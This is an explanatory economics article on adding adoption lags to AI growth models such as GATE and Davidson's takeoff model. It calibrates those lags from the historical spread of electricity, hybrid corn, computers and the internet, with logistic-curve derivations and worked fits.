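# Setting adoption lags in AI growth models from the history of electricity, computers and the internet

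## What an adoption lag is and why AI growth models need one

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Economists have estimated these lags for steamships, telephones, electricity and a dozen other technologies, and they often last decades. This matters for AI forecasts because some of the best-known models of AI and economic growth assume that the economy gets the benefit of an AI system as soon as the system can do the work.

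A growth model is a set of equations that tracks an economy's output from year to year, given its workers, its capital (machines, buildings, software) and how efficiently it combines them. Economists measure that efficiency as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A shoe factory's TFP stays the same if it doubles its staff and machines and makes twice as many shoes, but rises if it makes more shoes with the same staff and machines. Statisticians calculate TFP growth as the output growth that remains after they account for extra labour and capital (Sytsma, 2025, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*).

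### Where the delay is missing

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is a good example of an AI growth model. In it, investment buys chips and better algorithms, which together make up "effective compute". The amount of effective compute determines what share of labour tasks AI can automate. That share affects output, and some of the output is reinvested in AI. The model includes frictions that slow the building of AI, such as rising costs for expanding the stock of chips quickly, but nothing in this sequence slows firms' adoption of AI that already exists.

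Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, are open about this. In their account of the model, AI has "automated" a task once it is capable of performing it, whether or not anyone has put it to work. On the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it reaches 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They tried three brakes: AI developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. With all three switched on, the model still gives 12% growth at the point where AI has automated 40% of tasks. None of the three is a delay in adoption, and Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics have criticised the model for leaving one out. (In its documentation, Epoch AI warns users that the results depend on the assumptions and are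 not its own forecasts.)

An earlier model has the same gap. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lists as a limitation that the model "assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI", and concludes that its growth rates for world output are probably too high. Ten years before AI can take over all cognitive tasks, the median simulation has world output doubling every 21 years; one year before, it doubles in 0.7 years. Davidson does allow a little time for adjustment, since AI counts as able to "readily" do a task only if organisations could profitably rearrange their work around it within a year. But the year applies to organisations that make the change a priority, which most organisations don't.

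Davidson's rule of thumb is that if AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If AI can do half of all tasks and firms use it for all of those, output at least doubles. If firms use equally capable AI for only half of the tasks it can do, x is 0.25 and output rises by at least a third.

Slow adoption also slows the development of AI itself, because in both models higher output pays for more chips and research. Davidson therefore expects deployment delays to push back the arrival of more capable systems, though perhaps not by much, because AI research and chip production do not deal directly with customers and so should meet less regulation and distrust than a bank would. This suggests that a single adoption lag for the whole economy may not be enough.

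Expert surveys also distinguish what AI can do from how much the economy uses it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Not all of this 69-year gap should be read as adoption delay, because Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of a single question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, but framing effects of that size would explain only part of the gap.

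Adding a delay to a model takes little algebra. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) does it with one extra equation, in which the technology a country uses catches up with the world frontier at a set speed. Choosing that speed is harder. Economists call this kind of choice calibration. The modeller takes an observed number, the calibration target, and sets a parameter so that the model reproduces it. For example, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) sets the weight of capital in production at 0.3 to be consistent with the roughly 70% of income that American workers have received since the Second World War. Epoch AI concedes that there is still very little evidence for calibrating many of the parameters in models like GATE. AI adoption has only a few years of data, so modellers look for targets in the history of electricity, computers and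 the internet. The target has to measure the same thing as the parameter, which is difficult to ensure because "lag" can mean more than one thing.

### Three durations that go by one name

People use "the lag" for at least three stretches of time.

An adoption lag, in the strict sense that Comin and Hobijn use, is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. They put the average at 47 years across the countries and technologies they study.

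The technology then spreads from first use to widespread use. A convenient measure of this stage is the spread time, which is the number of years the adoption share (the fraction of potential users who have the technology) takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level.

Finally, the productivity delay is the time between adopting a technology and getting more output per unit of input from it. A firm can own a technology for years before learning to do anything much better with it.

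Electricity in American factories shows all of them. Most of the dates come from *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

| Date | Event in the United States | Place on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | Thomas Edison invents the incandescent bulb | One possible date of invention |
| 1882 | The Pearl Street power station opens in New York | Another date of invention; first commercial supply |
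| 1894 | Electricity provides about 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry | Spread begins, by one rule |
| 1919 | Electricity provides just over 50% of factory power | Spread half done; fast productivity growth begins |
| 1929 | Electricity provides nearly 80% of factory power | Spread levels off; a decade of fast productivity growth ends |

Electricity's adoption lag was short in the United States, as expected given that Edison worked there. His Pearl Street power station opened in 1882, three years after the bulb. Comin and Hobijn use Pearl Street itself as the date of invention, which makes the lag zero. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electric era only when the technology reaches 1% of use in the median industry, which happened around 1894, twelve years after Pearl Street. They do not insist that 1% is the right threshold, but they can apply the same rule to computers.

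The spread took far longer, at 35 years from 1894 to the plateau of about 1929, or 47 years from Pearl Street. Comin and Hobijn's average adoption lag is also 47 years, but this is a coincidence because the two figures measure different periods. An adoption lag ends when a country begins to use a technology, which is where the 47 years from Pearl Street start.

Productivity responded even more slowly. David and Wright find that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Much of the delay had to do with buildings. Factories had been laid out around a steam engine or water wheel that turned long overhead shafts, and owners had no reason to scrap a plant that still worked. Many simply added large electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which was known as group drive. The big savings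 came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines placed in the order the work required. Power from central stations had also become much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants.

Official statistics can make the lag look longer than it is. Sytsma describes a "productivity J-curve" in which measured productivity growth can fall before it picks up, because firms spend heavily on redesigning processes and retraining staff, and national accounts treat much of that spending as a running cost instead of an investment.

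The length of electricity's productivity delay depends on when the count starts. Sytsma counts from the first electric motors and lights in factories, in the 1880s and 1890s, to the 1920s, a delay of roughly three decades or more. If the count starts in 1919, when electricity passed half of factory power, the delay almost disappears, because the productivity surge and the last stage of the spread fell in the same decade. The productivity delay overlaps with the spread, so a modeller cannot simply add the durations together. Adding 12 years until arrival, 35 years of spread and a 30-year productivity delay to 1882 would put the gains in 1959, three decades after the surge ended.

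There is also some doubt about how much of the surge electricity caused. David and Wright themselves attribute part of it to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier and firms hired and managed workers differently. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds no general boost to productivity from its spread. Of the three durations, the productivity delay is the one with the least reason to be treated as constant across technologies.

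### The logistic curve

For the spread itself there is a standard formula. Zvi Griliches used it in 1957 to describe how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn, work that Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, treat as the starting point of the field. The curve is S-shaped: a slow start among a few early users, a steep middle, and a slow finish as the last holdouts come round. Its equation is

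$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \exp(-k(t - m))}$$

Here A(t) is the adoption share at date t. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops; it may be well below 100%. The midpoint date m is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling: put t = m and the exponential equals 1, so A = K/2. Changing m slides the whole curve earlier or later without altering its shape. The growth rate k sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, adoption grows at a rate of about k a year, so k = 0.25 means growth of about 25% a year, continuously compounded. As the curve nears its ceiling that growth fades, and at any moment the rate is k(1 − A/K). (Fink and colleagues write the exponent as −(a + kt), with different letters; the midpoint is then −a/k.)

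The spread time follows from the formula in a few lines. Let p be adoption as a fraction of the ceiling, so that A = pK. Then

$$1 + \exp(-k(t - m)) = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = m + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.1 the logarithm is ln(1/9), or −ln 9, and at p = 0.9 it is +ln 9. The time between the two dates is

$$\frac{2\ln 9}{k} = \frac{\ln 81}{k} \approx \frac{4.39}{k}$$

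The spread time doesn't depend on K or m, so two technologies can have the same spread time even if one ends up in every home and the other in a fifth of them, or if one arrives fifty years after the other. To calibrate a model to a spread time of 30 years, a modeller sets k to 4.39/30, or about 0.146.

| Growth rate k | Doubling time early on | From 1% to 10% of the ceiling | Spread time (10% to 90%) |
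|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 9.6 years | 17.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |

The third column shows that adoption is under way well before the spread time begins. With k at 0.25, a technology that has reached 1% of its ceiling needs almost another decade to reach 10%. The logistic curve never reaches zero, however far back you follow it, so modellers have to take a technology's start date from outside the formula.

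### How many users, and how much use

The logistic curve describes how many people, firms or countries use a technology at all, which economists call the extensive margin. The intensive margin is how much each of them uses it. An office worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same on the extensive margin as one who hands it half the day's work, but their effects on output are very different.

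The logistic curve that describes the share of potential users who have adopted a technology (the extensive margin) does not describe how much they use it (the intensive margin). *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that technologies no longer spread logistically once the data include the intensive margin. A share of users cannot go above 100%, so it has to flatten out, whereas the electricity a household uses can keep rising for decades after it is connected. Comin and Hobijn's own data combine both margins (kilowatt-hours generated, telegrams sent, tonnes of shipping), so they do not fit S-curves to them.

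GATE uses the same two terms differently. Its extensive margin is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and its intensive margin is the number of "digital workers" available to perform them. Both describe what AI could supply, so an extensive margin of 30% in GATE does not mean that 30% of firms have adopted AI.

### What a modeller has to decide

A modeller therefore has to decide which duration the model needs before looking up historical numbers. A model of world output needs adoption lags because countries start using a technology at different times. It also needs a spread time for each country once it has started. A model of the United States alone probably doesn't need an adoption lag. Either model needs a productivity delay if early users get less out of the technology than later ones, but the modeller must then avoid counting the same years twice.

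The next choice is whether to track adoption by person, firm or task, and in which industries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), software developers were widely using AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. AI systems for medical diagnosis that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals can deploy them widely. Averaging these two lags would not give an accurate figure for either group.

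The measured lag also depends on the start date. For generative AI, that could be the first large language model or the first mass-market chatbot, and the choice can change the lag by years. Electricity took 50 years to level off in American factories if we count from Edison's bulb, but 35 if we count from 1894.

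## Ways of writing adoption into a growth model

Modellers can make AI use lag behind AI capability in four main ways. Each changes a different part of the model and needs different numbers.

| Form | Equation | What the modeller supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Y(t) = Y\*(t − L) | The delay L |
| Adoption share as a multiplier | Y(t) = Y₀(t) × [1 + A(t)G(t)] | A path for the adoption share A and for the potential gain G |
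| Law of motion | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K(t)) | The growth rate k, a starting share and a path for the ceiling K |
| Choice by firms | A firm adopts once π ≥ (r + d)F | Each firm's extra yearly profit π and fixed cost F, the interest rate r, and the rate d at which the fixed cost falls |

Here Y is actual output, Y₀ is output without AI, and Y\* is potential output, or what the economy would produce if it used every AI system as soon as the system could do the work. The law of motion and the firms' rule give only an adoption share, so a modeller must also put that share into an equation for output, such as the multiplier.

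### A fixed delay

The simplest option is to give the economy the technology of L years ago. If potential output grows at a constant rate g, it multiplies by exp(gL) in L years, so the economy falls short of its potential by

$$1 - \frac{Y(t)}{Y^*(t)} = 1 - e^{-gL}$$

With a ten-year delay and 2% growth, gL is 0.2 and the economy produces 18% less than it could. At 20% growth, gL is 2 and the loss is 86%. (These are continuously compounded rates. With annual compounding the second figure is 84%.)

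| Delay | Shortfall at 2% growth | At 5% growth | At 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 10 years | 18% | 39% | 86% |
| 20 years | 33% | 63% | 98% |

A constant delay has no effect on long-run growth. In logs, ln Y(t) = ln Y\*(0) + g(t − L), a straight line with slope g for any L. A longer delay only moves the line down. An economy that is always ten years behind a frontier growing at 2% a year is poorer than the frontier but also grows at 2% a year, so someone forecasting long-run growth could reasonably ignore the delay.

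This is no longer safe when growth accelerates. The delayed economy now grows at the rate the frontier had L years ago, and the shortfall depends on all the growth since then:

$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{t-L}^{t} g(s)\,ds\right)$$

Suppose potential growth jumps from 2% to 20% at the start of 2030 and the delay is ten years. Actual output keeps growing at 2% until 2040. It is 18% below potential in 2030, 67% below in 2035 and 86% below from 2040 onward. A model without the delay would overstate annual growth by 18 percentage points throughout the decade.

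*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) puts a fixed adoption delay into a model of developing countries. At the frontier, AI raises the growth rate by 16 percentage points over a 15-year transition, and developing countries get the same boost ten years later. By year 25, incomes in a developing country that adopts at once are 4.95 times as high as in an otherwise identical one that adopts late. The ratio then stays constant because nothing in the model closes the gap.

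In this model, only AI's contribution to growth arrives late, while ordinary growth continues as before. This is usually the better choice for modeling AI's effect on growth. If AI adds one percentage point to growth of 2%, a ten-year delay to AI's contribution leaves output 10% below potential, whereas a ten-year delay to all growth leaves it 26% below.

A weakness of the fixed delay is that it assumes nobody uses a system for the first L years and everybody uses it after that. Taken literally, a ten-year delay means that the economy in 2026 runs on the AI of 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. The fixed delay also keeps L the same however good or cheap AI becomes.

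### An adoption share that multiplies the gain

A modeller can account for partial adoption by estimating the gain from full adoption and multiplying it by the adoption share. If AI would raise output by 50% if everyone used it, and the adoption share is 20%, output rises by 10%. AI projections by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the OECD all work roughly this way.

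The method is easy to follow, and historical adoption curves can go straight into it, but the modeller has to be clear about what A is a share of. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and the adoption share is 50%. If that means half of firms (by output) use AI for everything it can do, then under Davidson's 1/(1 − x) rule those firms double their output and total output rises by half. If it means every firm uses AI for half of what it can do, total output rises by only a third.

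The difference is larger when AI labour is abundant. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, also gives an upper limit, which on its best-guess settings is the cube of the lower one. If half of firms adopt AI fully, those firms could then produce eight times as much. Output for the whole economy would be 4.5 times as high, compared with about 2.4 times if every firm uses AI for half of what it can do. The tasks that people still do hold back output, and when every firm adopts AI partially, each has more of these tasks than a firm that adopts it fully.

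This approach has two other weaknesses. The multiplier gives each new user the average gain, although the firms that adopt first probably have the most to gain. The path of A also comes from outside the model, so a much better AI system raises G but does not speed up adoption.

### A law of motion with a rising ceiling

The next form gives adoption its own equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K(t)}\right)$$

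With a constant ceiling K, the solution is the ordinary logistic curve, but K can rise as AI improves. A modeller might set K to the share of tasks that AI can do at a profit.

Raising the ceiling makes almost no difference to growth early on, when A is far below it, but a great deal once A is close to it. If k is 0.5, the ceiling is 20% and adoption has reached 18%, adoption is growing at only 5% a year. If a new generation of AI then lifts the ceiling to 60%, growth jumps to 35% a year. Adoption can therefore look finished and then take off again, which a single logistic curve can't reproduce.

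If the ceiling grows at a steady rate c, and c is smaller than k, adoption settles at a fraction 1 − c/k of the ceiling. With k at 0.5 and a ceiling rising 10% a year, adoption settles at 80% of the ceiling, about 2.2 years behind it. With k at 0.25, it settles at 60%, about 5.1 years behind. If the ceiling grows faster than k, adoption keeps falling further behind until the ceiling slows down, which it eventually must because no share can exceed 100%. The delay is therefore a result of the model, and it gets longer when capability grows faster.

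The equation needs a starting share above zero, because A stays at zero if there are no users for others to copy. It also needs a path for K(t), which nobody observes directly. Because k is fixed, even an AI system that pays for itself in a week spreads among its first users no faster than a mediocre one.

### Adoption chosen by firms

In the last form, adoption depends on profit. A firm pays a fixed cost F to reorganise its work, clean up its data and train its staff to use AI, and then earns an extra profit of π a year. If it waits a year, it loses π but saves the interest on F, and F may also fall. It should therefore adopt once π ≥ (r + d)F, where r is the interest rate and d is the annual rate at which F falls, provided that π doesn't fall later. The adoption share is the fraction of firms that meet this condition.

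For example, let the fixed cost F be $1 million, the interest rate 10%, and the extra profit 1% of sales. If the fixed cost isn't falling, firms adopt when they have sales of at least $10 million. If better AI raises the extra profit to 5% of sales, firms with $2 million adopt too. But if the fixed cost is falling by 30% a year, the extra profit required to adopt now rises from $100,000 to $400,000 a year, and at 1% of sales only firms with $40 million or more adopt. Rapid progress can thus delay adoption, because firms have a reason to wait until adopting is cheaper.

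This form can also explain where a fixed delay comes from. In Comin and Hobijn's model the cost of adopting grows with the size of the market, so the delay comes out constant. Latham-Proença gets a constant delay without any fixed cost. Firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a worker, and machine costs fall at a steady rate. If they halve every h years, and the ratio of machine to labour costs is R times worse in a poorer country, that country follows the frontier with a delay of

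$$D = h \log_2 R$$

With costs halving every three years and a ratio ten times worse, D is about ten years. If costs halve every 18 months, D drops to about five years, and the transition at the frontier also takes half as long. This is a problem for models that combine very fast AI progress with a long fixed delay, since the same fall in costs should shorten both the transition and the delay. Latham-Proença accepts the point but adds that high returns may do little to speed adoption where the obstacle is a lack of electricity, skills, foreign currency or machines.

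If the difficulty of tasks follows a suitable bell-shaped distribution, this cost rule also produces a logistic curve. The same curve can therefore arise because firms copy each other, in which case k depends on how news spreads, or because they adopt when costs cross a threshold, in which case k doubles when costs fall twice as fast. A modeller can't tell from a good fit to past data which explanation is right, although the two give very different forecasts for a technology that is improving unusually quickly.

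Modelling firms' choices requires a lot of data. A modeller needs the whole distribution of costs and profits across firms, including for future AI systems. Latham-Proença doubts that anyone can measure these inputs well enough, and so sets the path of automation directly, using the cost model only to justify the path's shape and check the delay.

### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model uses none of these four forms. It calculates f(t), the share of tasks that AI can do, from effective compute. The share stays at its starting value until compute passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. Output at date t depends on f(t) at the same date. For each task in that share, output depends on the number of human workers plus the number of "digital workers". AI therefore starts contributing to a task as soon as it can do that task, which is equivalent to a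 fixed delay of zero.

A single "social planner" decides how much computing power to give each task. The planner weighs costs against benefits, somewhat as a firm would, but the only cost of using AI on a new task is the computing power to run it, with no cost for reorganising an office.

The starting value of f(t) is a partial exception. Epoch AI sets it so that computing's share of GDP in the model matches the real share. The simulation therefore starts close to actual use, and every later increase comes from capability alone.

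Most of GATE's frictions slow the supply of AI. Epoch AI's documentation gives a default exponent of 4 for the cost of expanding the stock of chips quickly, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, and a timescale of two years, based on how long chip factories take to build. Potlogea and Ho switched on three optional frictions, two of which work by reducing investment. The option that ties workers to their tasks comes closest to an adoption friction, because it affects how the economy adjusts to AI rather than how much AI there is. But even with this option, the economy starts using AI immediately.

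The paper's discussion of limitations mentions regulations that could keep AI out of some occupations, such as law, and AI companies that might hold back or speed up deployment for strategic reasons, but not slow adoption by ordinary firms. As of late November 2026, the documentation describes the same three options and no adoption delay.

Potlogea and Ho's reason for not adding more frictions is that a modeller who keeps adding them may just be forcing the model to produce the answer they wanted. This is a fair worry about a friction chosen because it lowers growth. It applies less to an adoption delay, which a modeller can set independently using two centuries of data.

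A modeller could easily add a delay by replacing f(t) in the output equation with f(t − L), where L is the length of the delay, or by multiplying f(t) by an adoption share. The effect on investment would be harder to handle, because GATE's planner would foresee the delay and change how much to invest in AI from the first year.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model works in much the same way. In its best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² operations (measured with 2020 algorithms) and all of them after one of 10³⁶. AI takes over a task once it is capable enough and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does that task. The model includes a delay between designing better chips and manufacturing them, but none between having an AI system and using it.

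Davidson accounts for deployment delays outside the model's equations. The model's main output is "takeoff" time, the time between AI being readily able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. Davidson then adjusts the simulated results by judgment, generally making takeoff about 30% longer. The 30% covers delays in using AI for AI research, the time people need to change jobs, and chores such as gathering data, so it isn't an estimate of adoption alone. Davidson also thinks a sudden jump in capabilities is more likely than the model allows, which would shorten takeoff.

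| Percentile | Simulated takeoff | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The median hardly moves, and the extra time shows up mainly in the slow scenarios.

These figures are about what AI could do. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* separates this "capabilities takeoff" from an "impact takeoff", the time AI takes to go from significantly affecting the world to transforming it. Davidson thinks the impact takeoff is probably more important but harder to forecast, and warns that the report's measures of it, such as the time for GDP growth to rise from 5% to 20%, leave out various possible delays.

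Delays don't necessarily make the impact takeoff slower. If regulators lift their restrictions gradually over decades, the takeoff will be slow. But if firms take ten years to adopt weak AI and only one year to adopt strong AI, the effects of both will arrive close together. A fixed delay can't represent this, because it moves every system's effects back by the same number of years. Davidson also expects deployment delays to shorten the time between AI adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI that could overpower humanity. He thinks the latter could come first, in which case GDP would be a poor warning sign.

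### How adoption feeds back on investment

In both models higher output pays for more AI development, a loop that Davidson also draws in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* In practice part of that money has to come from revenue, which AI companies earn only from customers who use their products. A simple way to write this is

$$I(t) = s\,\varphi\,A(t)\,G(t)\,Y_0(t) + E(t)$$

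where I is investment in AI, φ is the fraction of AI's gains that developers collect as revenue, s is the fraction of revenue they reinvest, and E is money from outside investors.

Davidson estimates that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. If developers collected a tenth of that, they would earn $1 trillion a year with full adoption and $200 billion with 20% adoption. Epoch AI estimates that the major AI firms spent around $200 billion on computing in 2024. Revenue at 20% adoption would just about cover that spending, but not the much larger sums that both models require later.

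Neither model contains this revenue term. In Davidson's model, investment speeds up when the world "wakes up" to AI, which happens once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, whether or not anyone has bought it. An extra four points of GDP growth also add four points to the growth of spending on training. In GATE, a planner divides up total output, and there are no prices or company revenues.

Outside money weakens the link between investment and current adoption, because investors can fund AI years before customers pay for it, based on the adoption they expect. In GATE, AI is put to use at once, and a planner who foresees this invests $25 trillion in 2025. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why real investment is so much lower, but one reason they suggest is that investors expect regulation to hold back adoption. A delay alone probably isn't enough to explain the gap. At a 5% discount rate, delaying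 revenue by ten years lowers its present value by 39%, but $25 trillion is more than a hundred times what the major AI firms spent in 2024.

Davidson's results also give a rough limit on how much the loop can matter for capabilities. In the best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does no useful work along the way and about 5 years if it does. Slow adoption could therefore lengthen takeoff by up to about seven years, but only if AI developers were as slow as everyone else to use their own systems. A model that includes the loop needs at least two adoption shares, one for AI research and one for all other work.

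## Fitting logistic curves to electricity, computers and the internet

A logistic adoption curve has three parameters: the ceiling K, the growth rate k and the midpoint date m. Modellers usually get them by fitting the curve to data on an earlier technology. The result depends heavily on choices made before the fit, such as the ceiling. The same data on electric motors in American factories give a spread time of 26 years with a ceiling of 86% and 44 years with a ceiling of 100%.

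### Hybrid corn

The method goes back to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), a study of how American farmers switched to a new kind of seed. Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. Griliches had yearly figures for the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He tried to explain the year-to-year changes with prices and yields, but the upward trend was so strong that these variables added nothing to the explanation.

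Griliches therefore asked when adoption of hybrid corn began in each area, how fast it rose and at what ceiling it levelled off. A logistic curve has no starting point, so he dated the start to when adoption reached 10% of its ceiling.

| State | Date at 10% of ceiling | Growth rate k | Ceiling K | Spread time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 years |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 years |
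| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 years |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 years |

Georgia's farmers started planting hybrid corn late mostly because they had no suitable seed. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell the most. A modeller who measured Georgia's delay from Iowa's start would wrongly attribute the years without suitable seed to farmers' slowness to adopt it.

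Once farmers could buy hybrid seed, profit explained much of the difference in how fast areas adopted it. Griliches multiplied each area's growth rate by its ceiling, to make areas with different ceilings comparable, and regressed the result on average corn acreage per farm and average yield before hybrids. The earlier yield mattered for profit because hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels. These two variables explained about two-thirds of the variation between states. Across districts, adoption was about 48% faster where the earlier yield was twice as high.

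The growth rate therefore varies with how profitable adoption is, so a modeller who takes k from electricity and applies it to AI implicitly assumes that adopting AI is about as profitable as adopting electricity was. However, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) acknowledges a weakness in the evidence on profit. Poor corn land and poor farmers were usually in the same places, so it is hard to tell whether low profits or poverty slowed adoption.

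### The procedure

With some additions, the steps are still the ones Griliches followed.

1. Choose whose adoption to count, and as a share of what. For electricity this could be homes, factories or horsepower.
2. Choose a start date. The fit itself doesn't need one, but any statement of the form "half of workers after ten years" does.
3. Choose the ceiling K. Griliches plotted each area's data on special graph paper and tried different ceilings until the points lay roughly on a straight line.
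4. Transform each share A into ln(A/(K − A)), and drop observations below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling.
5. Fit a straight line to the transformed shares by least squares.
6. Report k, m and the spread time with their uncertainty.

The transformation works because the logistic equation rearranges to

$$\ln\frac{A}{K - A} = k(t - m)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope k, crossing zero at the midpoint date m. The spread time is 4.39/k.

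Step 4 drops the extremes because the transformation magnifies small errors there. With a ceiling of 100%, mistaking a share of 50% for 51% changes the transformed value by 0.04. Mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.70, nearly 18 times as much.

The main alternative is nonlinear least squares, which finds the values of K, k and m that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the original shares. An error of one percentage point then counts the same anywhere on the curve, so there is less reason to drop the extremes. The method can also estimate the ceiling instead of leaving it to judgment, but it does this well only if adoption has already slowed.

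### A worked example: electric motors in factories

Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) gives the horsepower of the electric motors and of the steam engines, water wheels and other engines that drove factory machinery. Calculated from these figures, electric motors' share of total horsepower was 0.3% in 1889, 4.8% in 1899, 24.7% in 1909, 53.1% in 1919, 78.4% in 1929 and 86.1% in 1939.

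The ceiling has to be set first, and it should be below 100% because motors never took over completely. Atack and Bateman's figures for later years in *Power in manufacturing*, which use a slightly different total, put motors at about 85% of factory horsepower in 1954 and 84% in 1962. Devine put the share at just over 85% in the early 1980s. A ceiling of 86% is therefore reasonable, and the 5-to-95% rule then leaves four dates.

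| Year | Share A | ln(A/(K − A)), with K = 86% | Share on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | −2.82 | 5.1% |
| 1909 | 24.7% | −0.91 | 21.9% |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 0.48 | 55.8% |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 2.34 | 78.2% |

The average date is 1914, so the four dates lie −15, −5, 5 and 15 years from the average. Write y for the transformed share. The least-squares slope is

$$k = \frac{\sum (t - 1914)\,y}{\sum (t - 1914)^2} = \frac{84.3}{500} \approx 0.169$$

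The average of the four transformed shares is −0.229. The line passes through that value in 1914 and rises by 0.169 a year, so it reaches zero 1.4 years later:

$$m = 1914 + \frac{0.229}{0.169} \approx 1915.4$$

The spread time is 4.39/0.169, or 26 years.

The points' scatter around the line gives k a standard error of 0.007. With only four points and two estimated parameters, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.138 to 0.199. This implies a spread time of 22 to 32 years. The interval for the midpoint runs from about 1913 to 1917.

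The line's r² is 0.997, but almost any series that rises steadily from near zero to near its ceiling gives a high r² after the transformation. Griliches, whose state fits had r² values between 0.89 and 0.99, warned against taking them at face value. Such values measure fit to the transformed data, give less weight to errors in the middle of the curve and exclude the extremes that step 4 removed.

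Other data and methods give similar results. Atack and Bateman have figures for more years, and a fit to seven dates from 1899 to 1927 gives a spread time of 25 years, again with a ceiling of 86%. A nonlinear least squares fit to all six of Devine's dates from 1889 to 1939 gives a ceiling of 89% and a spread time of 29 years (95% interval 24 to 38).

The fit is worse at the beginning. The curve in the table implies that motors provided 1.0% of factory power in 1889, more than three times the real figure. Motors spread faster in the 1890s than later. With the right ceiling but only the figures for 1889 and 1899, the same formula gives a k of 0.29 and a spread time of 15 years. A curve fitted to the first few years of AI use could overstate the speed of adoption in the same way.

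### Homes, computers and the internet

Homes got electricity later than factories. About 8% of American dwellings used it in 1907 and 67% in 1932. The 1940 census, the first to ask about lighting, found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. The figure for 1950 was 94%, according to *Living Standards in U.S.*, a newspaper article of the time that reported the Census Bureau's results. A ceiling of 100% makes sense for this curve because nearly every American household now has electricity.

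The best source for computers is the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households that has occasionally asked workers whether they use a computer at work. About 25% did in October 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993, 50% in 1997 and 56% in 2003. Growth had slowed a lot by 2003, which suggests a ceiling of around 60%, but a modeller who expects nearly every job to involve a computer eventually might choose 100%.

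Modellers who lack a data series often build a curve from one well-known figure, as with the internet at work. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, finds that 40 to 50% of workers are using a major new technology a decade after its first mass-market product. For the internet, Arnon takes that product to be the Netscape browser and dates it to 1995, which implies that about 45% of workers were using the internet in 2005. One point cannot determine a curve with three parameters. The last two rows of the table are not fits in the same sense as the others, because they also assume a ceiling of 100% and a share of 1% at the start date.

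| Series | Dates used | Ceiling K | Growth rate k | Midpoint m | Spread time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors' share of factory power | 1899–1929 | 86% | 0.169 | 1915 | 26 years (22–32) |
| Motors' share of factory power | 1909–1939 | 100% | 0.100 | 1919 | 44 years (29–90) |
| Homes with electricity | 1907–1950 | 100% | 0.119 | 1927 | 37 years (31–47) |
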